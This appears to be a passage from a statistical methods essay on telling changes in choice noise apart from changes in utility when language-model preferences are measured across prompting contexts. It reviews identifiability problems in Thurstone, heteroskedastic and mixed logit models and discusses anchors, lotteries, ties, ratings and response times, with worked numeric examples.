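Asking a language model the same question in a thousand fresh conversations gives a thousand independent answers to one wording, but any quirk of that wording can affect all of them. If a phrase in one context's prompt happens to make one outcome sound worse, the test will show a highly significant difference that is real for those prompts but may disappear under a paraphrase. To allow for this, the researcher can write several versions of each prompt and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole versions instead of single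 answers.

If the answers are not independent, the statistic is too large even for a single wording. In the worked example, counting each of the 50 votes per pair twice would add no information, but it would raise the statistic from 2.8 to 5.7 and cause the test to reject equal preferences when it otherwise would not.

The choice of pairs can also create false differences in utility between contexts. When a language model's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting utilities depend partly on which pairs the researcher asked about. An adaptive design may choose different pairs in each context and so produce different fitted utilities from identical choice probabilities. Asking about the same pairs equally often in every context avoids this.

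With enough data, even a valid test will reject equal preferences because of a difference too small to matter. Suppose the Reddit gaps are 1 and 0.52, instead of the 1 and 0.5 that an exact halving would give. The rate of choosing M over B is then 62.7% instead of 62.2%. With 100,000 votes per pair in each context, the statistic would be about 14 and the p-value about 0.0001. The p-value does not measure the size of the departure, so researchers also need to report how far the gaps are from proportional. Here, M has moved from 50% to 52% of the way from B to A.

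## Noise that varies by option, by task or at random

The Swait–Louviere test gives each context a single noise scale, so it can reject equal preferences just because the noise changed more for some choices than for others. A chooser may find some outcomes harder to judge and some questions harder to answer, and its consistency may also vary from prompt to prompt for unmeasured reasons. Researchers have models for all three kinds of variation, but each model needs an extra assumption to separate noise from utility, and the results can depend more on that assumption than on the observed choices.

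### A separate spread for each outcome

Thurstone's Case III, which Mazeika and colleagues fit to language models, gives each outcome its own mean and spread. A larger spread brings all of an outcome's choice rates closer to 50%, so it lowers a good outcome's win rate and raises a bad one's. Unequal noise can therefore change which outcome wins most often even if no utility changes.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.9 and 0. In the first context, all three have a spread of 1. In the second, A's spread is 3, B's is 0.1 and C's is still 1. Each pair comes up equally often, and the noise is normal and independent.

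| | All spreads 1 | Spreads of 3, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 53% | 51% |
| A over C | 76% | 62% |
| B over C | 74% | 81% |
| A's overall win rate | 64% | 57% |
| B's overall win rate | 60% | 65% |
| Bradley–Terry utilities (A, B, C) | 1.15, 1.04, 0 | 0.83, 1.06, 0 |

In the second context, B wins more often overall than A, although A still has the higher mean. The Bradley–Terry model assumes equal noise, so it also ranks B first. Because this reverses the order, the Swait–Louviere test would reject equal preferences given enough answers, and a researcher might report that the chooser now values B more than A. A median-based method would still rank A first, because A wins the majority of its direct comparisons with B. But that majority is only 51.3%, so it would take more than 5,000 answers to put it two standard errors above an even split.

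Estimating a separate spread for each outcome takes many more parameters. With n outcomes there are n means and n spreads, and fixing the zero point and the unit leaves 2n − 2 free parameters. Three outcomes therefore have four free parameters but only three choice rates, so different parameter values can produce the same rates. In both rows below, the chooser picks A over M 84% of the time, M over B 84% of the time and A over B 98% of the time.

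| Mean (A, M, B) | Spread (A, M, B) | Gap A–M divided by gap M–B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| 2, 0.75, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 | 1.67 |

A common change in noise preserves the ratio of utility gaps, but the choices here do not identify that ratio. If the first row described the neutral context and the second the Reddit context, M would have lost value without any change in the choices.

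Four outcomes give six choice rates for six parameters, and with more outcomes the rates outnumber the parameters. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes have 998 parameters, far fewer than the number of possible pairs. Having enough rates is necessary but not sufficient to determine the parameters, because if all the means were equal, every rate would be 50% whatever the spreads were.

The spreads also depend on the assumption that noise is independent across outcomes. Noise affects a choice between two outcomes only through the variance of the difference between them, which is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If every outcome has a variance of 1 and all the covariances are 0, every difference has a variance of 2. If A instead has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with each other outcome, the variance of the difference between A and any of them is 2 + 1 − 2 ×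 0.5, which is still 2. So a chooser that is equally noisy about everything makes the same choices as one that is noisiest about A, and adding outcomes would not help distinguish them.

*Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (Tsai, 2000) groups sets of variances and covariances into equivalence classes and works out the classes for Case III and Case V in full. *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt) covers more general models that leave the covariances unrestricted. When each judge compares many pairs, the data also show which choices tend to go together. *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* (Tsai) examines which models remain equivalent in that case. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation does not provide this extra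 information.

A researcher who accepts independence can extend the Swait–Louviere test by requiring the same means in every context and leaving all the spreads free. With 50 outcomes and five contexts, the separate fits have 490 parameters and the restricted model has 298, which gives 192 degrees of freedom, the same as with one noise scale per context. A rejection would be evidence of a relative utility change even if the noise had changed unequally across outcomes. But the free spreads can also absorb part of a real change in utility, so the extended test may miss changes that the original would detect.

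### Noise that depends on the question or the group

Heteroskedastic models usually let the noise scale depend on features that the researcher has measured. With normal noise, a common form is

P(A over B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / exp(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z is a feature of the question, the chooser or the setting, and its γ is its effect on the logarithm of the noise scale. If z is 1 for long descriptions of outcomes and 0 for short ones, a γ of 0.69 means long descriptions double the noise scale. A model with one such feature for each context after the first is the same as the shared-utilities model in the Swait–Louviere test, except that it uses the normal curve.

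The features can also describe how hard a choice is. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) suggest a measure of how similar the options are, citing Swait and Adamowicz (2001). In their own surveys, they tried to explain differences in noise with the number of options, the number of attributes and the number of attributes on which the options differed. None of these helped, and neither did the limited information they had about respondents.

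Sociologists met the same problem when comparing groups of people. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, analysed the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to associate professor. In separate logit models, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not mean that men gained more from publishing. All five of the women's coefficients were between 25% and 86% of the size of the men's. Allison suggested that unmeasured influences might vary more among women, whose careers were more diverse. This greater variation would shrink all their coefficients even if each measured influence had the same underlying effect on both groups.

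He therefore fitted a model with the same underlying coefficients for men and women but different amounts of noise, and estimated the men's noise scale to be 26% lower. Allowing the coefficients to differ as well did not improve the fit significantly (7.10 on four degrees of freedom, p = 0.13), and neither did allowing only the effect of articles to differ (2.30 on one degree of freedom).

Allison concluded that unequal noise could readily explain the apparent difference between men and women in the effect of articles. But his results don't show that the effect was equal. When he let it differ, the estimates were still 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, and the difference in noise was no longer significant. He warned readers not to draw substantive conclusions from the example. He also acknowledged that if every true effect were 40% smaller for women, the whole difference would appear in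 his test as a difference in noise, however large the sample.

Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argued that Allison's method can have serious problems and that researchers should not use it routinely. Kuha and Mills called the problem of group comparisons "largely chimerical", pointing out that the continuous propensity behind a yes-or-no outcome is often only a mathematical device. A researcher who wants to know how articles affect the chance of promotion can study that chance directly, but that approach doesn't help anyone who wants to say what a language model values.

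Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, also regards the propensity as hypothetical, but he keeps the noise parameter and offers a second interpretation of it. One of his examples is a survey that asked whether sport was important in people's lives. In a standard logit model, the effect of marital status differed between men and women, but Tutz could drop that interaction after adding a noise parameter for gender. The new parameter divides every effect among women by about 1.6. This could mean that women's answers are noisier, or that age, family size and marital status influence women's answers less. On the second reading, the parameter describes an interaction between gender and all the other variables rather than noise. Both readings share one formula, so the data cannot distinguish them. A similar alternative explanation for Allison's results is that promotion committees formed more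 definite opinions about men than about women.

Tutz shows that the noise parameter is not identified with only one explanatory variable. With several, the researcher can estimate it by assuming that at least one of them does not interact with gender. Tutz chooses which interactions to drop by testing them in the standard model, but equal fitted effects show that an interaction is absent only if the noise is also equal. If women's noise scale is 1.6 times men's, a variable with equal fitted effects in both groups has a true effect 1.6 times as large among women.

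In the sport survey, for example, the estimated effect of age was almost the same for men (−0.029) and women (−0.030) in the standard model, but −0.036 for men and −0.022 for women in Tutz's final model. He preferred the final model because it scored better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It fits the answers slightly worse than the standard model but has four fewer parameters.

Heteroskedastic models can also be very sensitive to the choice of features. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 choices each, using two variables that affected utility and two others that affected noise. Even when the fitted model had exactly the right form, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values only 82–86% of the time. Keele and Park then introduced errors into the noise part of the model:

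| Noise part of the fitted model | Error in the two utility coefficients |
|---|---|
| One variable replaced by another that correlates with it at 0.9 | −36%, −36% |
| One variable replaced by another that correlates with it at 0.7 | −56%, −56% |
| One variable left out | −66%, −65% |
| No allowance for unequal noise | −50%, −50% |

In these simulations, leaving out one relevant noise variable was worse than ignoring all the noise differences. But the two coefficients in each row are too small by almost the same percentage, so their ratio stays nearly correct. The variables that affected noise were unrelated to those that affected utility, which probably helped. In Manski and Thompson's simulations, where one attribute affected both, the logit model could get even the sign of that attribute's weight wrong.

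Errors in the utility part of the model distorted the estimates more. When Keele and Park replaced one utility variable with another that correlated with it at 0.9, all four coefficients came out 61–70% too small. The same substitution in an ordinary probit model with constant noise caused errors of 8% and 19%.

Keele and Park also reanalysed a 1995 study by Alvarez and Brehm, which used a heteroskedastic probit model to study opinions about abortion. The original study found that people with conflicting values had more variable opinions, and its measure of conflict was statistically significant for five of seven survey questions. Keele and Park recalculated the standard errors by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to random resamples of the data. The measure was then significant for only three.

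### Random differences in noise

People may also differ in consistency for reasons that no survey records. Mixed logit models deal with unrecorded differences in taste by treating each person's coefficients as random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one. Fiebig and colleagues added random differences in noise. In a simple version of their generalized multinomial logit model, person n's coefficient for attribute k is

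θ(n, k) = α(n) × [β(k) + η(n, k)]

Here β(k) is the average taste for the attribute, and η(n, k) is the person's departure from that average. The multiplier α(n) is the person's scale parameter, 1/s. It has a lognormal distribution, so it can't be negative. The model is an ordinary mixed logit if α is 1 for everyone. If η is 0 for everyone, people differ only in how consistently they choose. The full model adds a parameter that controls how much α also multiplies η.

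Fiebig and colleagues compared these models on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. In all ten surveys, a model with random noise scored better than one with only normally distributed tastes. The combined model scored best in seven surveys, and the model with differences in noise alone in the other three.

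In a survey about genetic testing, letting the level of noise vary between people raised the log-likelihood of a model with the same coefficients for everyone from −3,717 to −3,223, with one extra parameter. Letting tastes vary instead raised it to −2,500 but required 66 extra parameters. Variation in noise alone gave 71% of the improvement in fit from all forms of variation for mobile phones and 40–66% for medical tests, compared with 13–23% for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggested that people differ more in noise when the options are more complex.

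The improvement came largely from people at the extremes. In one pizza survey, 24 of the 328 respondents always chose the pizza with fresh ingredients, and another 27 always chose the cheaper one. Others chose almost at random. The combined model can represent people who always choose by one attribute with a very large α and a strong taste for that attribute, and people who choose almost at random with an α close to zero. A normal distribution of tastes gives too little weight to both groups.

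To check their method, Fiebig and colleagues simulated data sets with and without random noise. The Bayesian criterion was right for 68 of the 80. But apart from the effect of noise, the simulated tastes were always normally distributed, as the fitted models assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the criterion works when tastes are distributed differently.

Random noise may also make little difference to practical conclusions. In *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, Greene and Hensher (2010) found that accounting for it in a mixed logit model improved the fit. But leaving it out affected estimates of willingness to pay and price responses much less than leaving out differences in taste did.

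### The product of noise and taste

Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that random coefficients models cannot measure differences in noise between people, though they accept that such differences may exist. Choices depend only on θ, the product of scale α and taste, so the data can show how θ varies between people but not how much of that variation comes from each factor. When a researcher specifies separate distributions for α and taste, the estimated split depends on the shapes chosen.

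They demonstrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. For each assumed distribution of tastes, they fitted one model without random noise and another with it, which added one parameter.

| Assumed distribution of tastes | Log-likelihood without random noise | Log-likelihood with random noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
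| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

With normal tastes, the large gain of about 300 from one parameter may not be evidence that people differ in noise. The normal distribution fits these data badly because it extends on both sides of zero. The estimates for correlated normal tastes imply that about 37% of travellers prefer longer journeys and 10% prefer to pay more. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a skewed distribution with longer tails, which may fit better even if people don't differ in noise.

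Lognormal tastes avoid this problem, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. If the model already lets the two tastes correlate, random noise adds no new shape to their distribution. The log-likelihood then rises by only 2.8, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error because the two models are formally equivalent. If the model treats the tastes as uncorrelated, adding noise raises the log-likelihood by 136.4, because the shared multiplier makes the tastes correlate. A model that allows this correlation directly gains almost the same amount, reaching −9,326.7, without a separate noise parameter.

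In the first row, the coefficients imply that travellers would pay 37.91 kroner to save an hour when the model omits random noise, but 8.65 when it includes it. This figure is a ratio of coefficients, so a person's noise scale cancels out, and a correct model of noise alone should not have changed it much. But the multiplier in this model also has to account for real differences in taste, which distorts the estimated coefficients.

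Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why correlations between coefficients can't separate noise from taste. Differences in noise make the coefficients correlate across people, but tastes can also correlate for other reasons. In their example, some buyers of efficient appliances respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, while others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates. The first pattern creates a positive correlation between the two tastes, and the second creates a negative one. If differences in noise add a third influence and the overall correlation is 0.3, a researcher can't tell from the choices how much each contributed.

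With ten attributes, a mixed logit model that allows every correlation has 45 correlation parameters. The usual generalized model has one, which captures whatever correlation it can, from any source. A significant estimate of that parameter therefore doesn't show that noise differs. Researchers can test whether the full pattern of correlations matches the one noise alone would create. If the test doesn't reject that pattern, noise is a possible explanation, but the data may be too weak to reveal others.

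Many survey models include a constant for each option's general appeal, apart from its measured attributes. Fiebig and colleagues did not multiply these constants by α, because the estimates often became unstable when they did. Hess and Train also object to this common shortcut, because a change in the noise scale must affect every part of the fitted utility in the same proportion. If the constants stay fixed, α is no longer the inverse of the noise scale, though it may still improve the model's fit.

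### Treating prompts as random draws

Researchers who study language models can write many versions of each prompt and treat them as a random sample, much as survey researchers treat people. Hess and Rose's objection then applies to differences between prompts. Researchers can estimate from the choices how much the fitted utilities, u/s, vary from prompt to prompt, but not how much of that variation comes from u and how much from s.

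Even measuring the variation takes repeated answers. Fiebig and colleagues note that a model with random tastes is extremely hard to estimate when each person makes only one choice. With one answer per prompt, a researcher could hardly distinguish differences between prompts from randomness within each prompt. The researcher therefore needs to ask about several pairs under each prompt, each more than once.

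Pooling answers from different prompts makes variation between prompts look like noise. Suppose the gap between A and B averages 1 across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise within each prompt is normal with the same standard deviation. Under a prompt with the average gap, the language model picks A 84% of the time. Across all prompts it picks A 76% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1/√(1 + 1²), or 0.71. Allison's paper contains the same formula for the effect of an unmeasured influence. If a researcher wrote more varied prompts for the Reddit context than for the neutral one, the Reddit answers could look noisier even if the language model was equally consistent under every prompt.

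Fitting each prompt separately avoids that mistake but still leaves the sources of variation mixed. The log of a fitted gap is the log of the true gap minus the log of the noise scale. Suppose that, across prompts, the log fitted gaps for A over B and M over B each have a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.3. If the noise scale varies independently of the true gaps, each of the three rows below would produce those figures.

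| Variance of log noise scale | Variance of each log true gap | Covariance between the log true gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Noise could account for anywhere from none to 80% of the variance in each gap. It can't account for all of the variance, because the two fitted gaps would then always change by the same factor and their covariance would be 0.5. A researcher who assumes that the true gaps vary independently would choose the middle row and report that noise explains 60% of the variance. That figure would follow from the independence assumption, which most applications of the generalized model also make about tastes.

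The ratio of the two gaps is more informative because each prompt's noise scale cancels, leaving the variance of the ratio's logarithm at 0.4 in every row. If all the outcomes within a prompt share one noise scale, this variance means the relative utilities must differ between prompts. A researcher can calculate such ratios for each prompt and compare their distributions across contexts without deciding how much the noise varies.

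A model with random variation should also predict choices under prompts that the researcher did not use to fit it. *Flexibility without foresight* (2025) distinguishes a model's fit to the original data from its predictions for new people and from its predictions of new choices by the same people. For language models, new prompts are the equivalent of new people, so the researcher needs to set aside whole prompts instead of a random selection of answers. Good predictions would support the estimated distribution of u/s, but they would not separate utility from noise.

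Hess and Rose exempt two kinds of choice model from their objection. One explains differences in noise with measured features, such as prompt length, although those features may also reflect differences in taste. The other adds a second measurement of the noise, separate from the choices.

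## Anchors and measurements beyond choice

A researcher needs more than choices between outcomes to separate noise from utility. They can assume that certain outcomes keep their value in every context, or collect another kind of measurement, such as ratings or response times. Both approaches depend on a link to utility that stays the same across contexts, and for language models that link is often doubtful.

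### Outcomes as anchors

An anchor is an outcome whose utility the researcher assumes is constant. A single anchor, such as Trhlik and colleagues' "no change", fixes the zero point of the utility scale but not its unit.

Two anchors fix both. Suppose the researcher assumes that receiving a car is always worth 2 more than no change. If the fitted gap between them falls from 2 to 1, the noise must have doubled, so the researcher can double all the other fitted utilities before comparing contexts.

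If an anchor's value changes, the error spreads to the other outcomes. In the table, the noise scale is always 1, and only the outcome named in the first column changes in value.

| What happens in the second context | No change | Car | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| "No change" gains 1; only "no change" is an anchor | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| "No change" gains 1; both are anchors | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −8 |
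| The car gains 1; both are anchors | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | −2 |

With one anchor, every other outcome appears to lose 1, but with two, the error depends on where an outcome lies on the scale, and Z appears to lose 5. Anchors that are further apart reduce the error. If the car were worth 10 and gained 1, the gaps between other outcomes would shrink by 9% instead of 33%. But a chooser would almost always pick an outcome worth 10 over no change, so the researcher would have to estimate the gap between them through a chain of intermediate outcomes.

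Test designers have a similar problem when two versions of an exam differ in difficulty. They put some questions in both versions and use them to place all the scores on one scale, which they call linking. A shared question can become easier for unrelated reasons, for example because it leaked, so they check the shared questions against each other first. Researchers can do the same with several candidate anchors:

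| Candidate anchor | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utility, neutral context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fitted utility, Reddit context | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

Five anchors make ten pairs. In the six pairs without S, the Reddit gap is exactly half the neutral gap. The four pairs with S give ratios from −0.5 to 1.5, so S is the anchor that doesn't fit, and dropping it gives a factor of 0.5. A straight line fitted to all five anchors would give 0.6, and rescaling by that factor would make all the other gaps look 17% smaller than they are.

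This check assumes that most of the anchors kept their relative values. If P, Q and R were all sums of money and the value of money changed, they would still agree, and the researcher might drop the wrong anchors. Anchors of different kinds are safer. But even perfect agreement on a factor of 0.5 shows only that the gaps between the anchors all halved. To call that noise, the researcher must still assume that the anchors' utilities stayed the same.

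Factual questions could make that assumption easier to defend. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks open-weight language models to compare populations and half-lives as well as jokes and moral dilemmas. Which of two places has more people doesn't depend on whether the language model is writing for Reddit. If the fitted gaps for such questions halved, a change in values would be an unlikely explanation. But to apply this result to preferences, a researcher would have to assume that noise changes by the same factor in both kinds of question.

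The paper's main finding is that several latent orderings of the items predict the language models' answers better than a single ordering does, which complicates the use of any anchor. If a language model uses different orderings on different occasions, a context can change how often it uses each. An anchor's fitted utility could then shift even if its place in each ordering stayed the same.

### Money as the unit

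Economists often use money as an anchor. They write the utility of an option as

u = m × (dollars + w)

where m is the utility of one extra dollar and w is the dollar value of everything else about the option. Estimating w directly is called working in willingness-to-pay space. Hess stresses, in his note of November 2026, that this only changes the units of the model. A researcher can fix the noise scale and estimate m, or fix m and estimate the noise scale, and get the same model either way. Using money as the unit therefore adds no information about noise. The researcher still has to assume that a dollar has the same utility in every context.

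The next table shows what happens if it doesn't. In the neutral context, an extra $1,000 is worth 0.5, the gap between A and B is 2, and the noise scale is 1.

| What happens in the second context | Fitted utility of $1,000 | Fitted gap A–B | Dollar value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 | $4,000 |
| Noise doubles | 0.25 | 1 | $4,000 |
| All utilities halve, including that of money | 0.25 | 1 | $4,000 |
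| All utilities halve except that of money | 0.5 | 1 | $2,000 |
| The utility of money doubles, and so does noise | 0.5 | 1 | $2,000 |

The last two rows have identical fitted values, so no choices can distinguish a chooser that cares less about everything except money from one that cares more about money and answers more erratically. Hess makes this point about income in a footnote. A researcher can distinguish people for whom money matters more from people for whom everything else matters less if everyone's choices are equally noisy, but not if the noise may vary with income.

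A researcher can still compare how the dollar values of different outcomes change. If they all halve between contexts, a change in the value of money is a simple explanation, because it accounts for every case. If the dollar value of curing a disease halves while that of saving a forest stays the same, a change in the value of money can't be the whole explanation.

Measuring utility in dollars still has two practical problems. First, the utility of an extra dollar usually depends on how many dollars are already involved. In Hess's example, utility depends on the logarithm of cost, the trip costs 10 and saving one minute is worth 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by 30 values a 30-minute saving at 6, but the correct figure is 8.2. Dollar values from different contexts can therefore be compared only at the same reference amount. Second, a chooser that ignores money has no dollar values at all. If a language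 model's choices barely respond to sums of money, perhaps because it treats money as useless to itself, the estimated dollar values will be huge and unstable.

### Lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method places M between A and B by finding the chance p of A at which the chooser picks M and the lottery equally often. It doesn't need the noise curve to convert choice rates into distances. If a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, the fitted gap between the lottery and M is

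[p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) − u(M)] / s

This is zero when p = [u(M) − u(B)] / [u(A) − u(B)], which doesn't contain s. Noise only changes how steeply the choice rate rises around that point. If A, M and B have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and p is 0.75, the chooser picks the lottery 62% of the time with a noise scale of 1 and 56% with a noise scale of 2.

A uniform utility change doesn't move the indifference point either, so lotteries can't show whether a general shrinking came from noise or utility. Using lotteries also requires the chooser's attitude to risk to be the same in both contexts.

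In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used choice rates near 50% in this way to estimate people's utility for money. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes their experiment and shows how the method can mislead. In its example, a chooser whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next has a choice between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The chooser picks the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility because the chooser likes it much more on the occasions when it is preferred. The choice rate reaches 50% when the chance of winning is about 1 in 15, but the average utilities are equal at about 1 in 21. The 50% point matches the point of equal average utility only if the noise is balanced around zero.

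Language models can answer such questions very consistently. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine chat models a certain sum or a 50:50 gamble, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Five of the nine took the gamble on 94–99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and on at most 10% when it had the lower. Most of the nine preferred the certain sum when the expected values were equal. An indifference point is easy to find when choices switch this abruptly. But the models may be choosing by arithmetic, which they can't do for a lottery between a cured disease and a lost forest.

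The problem of separating noise from utility also arises on a small scale in the same study. Its model of choice gives losses an extra weight, which measures loss aversion. When both options are losses, that weight multiplies both values, so stronger loss aversion looks exactly like more consistent choice. Marks and Vollberg therefore measure loss aversion from gambles that pair a possible gain with a possible loss.

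### Finding the zero point

Fixing "no change" at 0 doesn't show that the chooser is neutral about it. In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), Ulf Böckenholt presents three methods that may locate the true zero point by comparing nested models. One model is nested in another if it is the same model with an added restriction, such as a zero at a particular place. The researcher tests whether the restriction makes the fit significantly worse, as in the Swait–Louviere test.

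Psychologists had worked on this problem for decades. Thurstone reported in *The Measurement of Value* that his laboratory in Chapel Hill had found the zero point of a utility scale by experiment and shown that subjective values can be added together. In *A rational origin obtained by the method of contingent paired comparisons*, Jones, Shuford and Bock (1960) also found a zero point, using paired comparisons.

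If values do add up, bundles of outcomes reveal the zero. Suppose B is at 0 on the fitted scale, M is at 1, A is at 2, and the bundle "both A and M" is at 4. If B's real value is k, then every real value is k higher than its fitted one. Additivity requires

4 + k = (2 + k) + (1 + k)

so k is 1, and the chooser regards B as mildly good. If the bundle were at 2 instead, k would be −1, which would make B bad and M neutral. The answer is still in units of noise, so this method leaves the unit open. It also fails when outcomes affect each other's value: a second kayak is rarely worth as much as the first.

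Marketing researchers sometimes ask directly whether each item is acceptable, and place the zero where the answers change from yes to no. But for a language model, "acceptable" could mean something different in a school essay than in a Reddit post.

### A "no preference" option

Allowing a third answer, "no preference", supplies information about noise that a forced choice between A and B does not. Suppose the chooser gives that answer whenever the difference between the two options, including noise, is smaller than a threshold t. With logistic noise, the rates of the other two answers are

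P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B) − t] / s))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp([u(A) − u(B) + t] / s))

These two rates determine the fitted gap and t/s. If the threshold is the same in two contexts, the change in t/s gives the change in noise. In the table, the utility gap starts at 2, and the noise scale and threshold start at 1.

| What happens in the second context | A | B | No preference | A's share if ties count as half |
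|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 5% | 22% | 84% |
| Noise doubles | 62% | 18% | 20% | 72% |
| Utilities halve | 50% | 12% | 38% | 69% |
| Noise and threshold both double | 50% | 12% | 38% | 69% |

Halving the utilities makes the chooser say "no preference" much more often, while doubling the noise makes it pick B more often instead. The method assumes that the chooser's threshold for stating a preference stays fixed, and the last row shows what happens if it doesn't. A chooser that knows its answers are noisy might require a larger difference before stating a preference, which would make it look as if its utilities had halved. Language models could easily shift their thresholds between tasks, because people expect balance in a school essay and strong opinions in a Reddit post.

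Researchers often discard the extra information. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), which trains a model to score the opening steps of solutions, counts each tie as half a win for each side. This is reasonable for ranking, but it reduces two rates to one. In the last column of the table, doubling the noise and halving the utilities both look like a weaker preference for A.

### Graded answers on a shared scale

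An answer scale with several grades has several thresholds. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used a personality questionnaire with seven grades. The language model read two statements and reported which described it better and by how much, with "About the same" as the middle grade. Nine language models each played 50 invented people with known personality profiles. For each person, the model completed the questionnaire twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

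The two statements in each pair were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale, so the models could hardly choose based on which sounded better. When the models rated single statements instead, the instruction to impress produced statistically significant shifts in the desirable direction on all five traits for all nine language models. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The matched pairs recovered the intended profiles somewhat less well, but most correlations with the true profiles were still 0.5 or higher.

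To compare scores across language models and instructions, Okada and colleagues fitted one item response model, the kind that exam boards use to link tests, to all the answers in each format. In this model, each statement has one strength, each pair has one set of thresholds, and each completed questionnaire has its own five trait scores. The strengths and thresholds act as anchors because the researchers constrained them to be the same for every language model and both instructions.

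The statistical model has no separate noise scale for each language model or instruction, although shared thresholds could have allowed it to estimate one. Differences in noise therefore show up in the trait scores and can affect the main result. Okada and colleagues measure faking by the average shift in a trait divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Suppose honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instruction to impress raises them by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect size is then 1. If noisier answers also pulled every score in the second condition halfway to 0, the effect size would fall to about 0.45. A format could therefore seem to reduce faking partly because it made the faked answers noisier. The correlations that Okada and colleagues plot against the effect sizes come from the honest answers, so they don't show whether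 this happened.

Junge and Reisenzein (2014) describe another way to measure strength of preference, maximum likelihood difference scaling. The judge decides which of two differences is larger, for example whether A exceeds M by more than M exceeds B. The method needs only choices, and it works even when the items are too far apart to confuse. This would help with a language model that always picks A over M and M over B, because those choices would reveal almost nothing about the sizes of the gaps. But halving every utility leaves the order of the differences unchanged, so these comparisons don't determine the unit of utility.

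### Ratings

The 2010 debate about snacks showed that ratings can separate noise from utility only if the chooser converts utility into points the same way in every context. Marks and Vollberg's results suggest that language models don't. They asked language models to rate, from −50 to +50, how happy or unhappy various wins and losses would make them. In one condition, each prompt contained a single outcome. In another, the model could see its earlier ratings, and in a third, it rated all 40 outcomes in one prompt.

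When the nine chat models rated outcomes one at a time, they gave even small sums strong ratings, and larger sums added little. When two of them rated all the outcomes together, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the fitted curves put a £10 gain 11 points above a £1 gain when it rated outcomes separately and 37 points above when it rated them together, though the sums and the question about feelings were the same. A researcher who treated a point as a fixed amount of utility would have concluded that Kimi cared more than three times as much about the difference when rating outcomes together.

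The ratings also differed from the choices. Eight of the nine language models rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they saw outcomes one at a time, but gains and losses had roughly equal weight in their choices. Marks and Vollberg tried to predict each language model's choices from its own ratings. This worked no better than predicting from the amounts of money, except for Kimi when it could see its earlier ratings. That advantage disappeared when the money-based model allowed each simulated participant to have its own preferences.

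A choice always involves a comparison, and once the language models could compare outcomes when rating them, most of the gap between gains and losses disappeared from the ratings too. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't conclude that language models have one set of values for feelings and another for choices. Research on contexts can remove one cause of changes in the scale by presenting the same outcomes together in every context, but a writing task could still make the language model's language more or less intense.

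### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions than over easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) use this to infer preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise. Choice rates alone aren't enough for this, because if A wins 60% of the time, it might win by small margins and lose by large ones, in which case B would have the higher average utility.

Response times carry information about the margins. In effect, the main theorem compares how many times A and B are picked within one second, within two seconds and so on. If A has at least as many picks as B at every cut-off, A's average utility is at least as high as B's. Large margins in B's favor would have produced quick picks of B, putting B ahead at some early cut-off. The theorem assumes only that a larger difference at the moment of choice always means a faster answer. If A leads overall but B leads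 among the fastest answers, the theorem doesn't determine which has the higher average utility.

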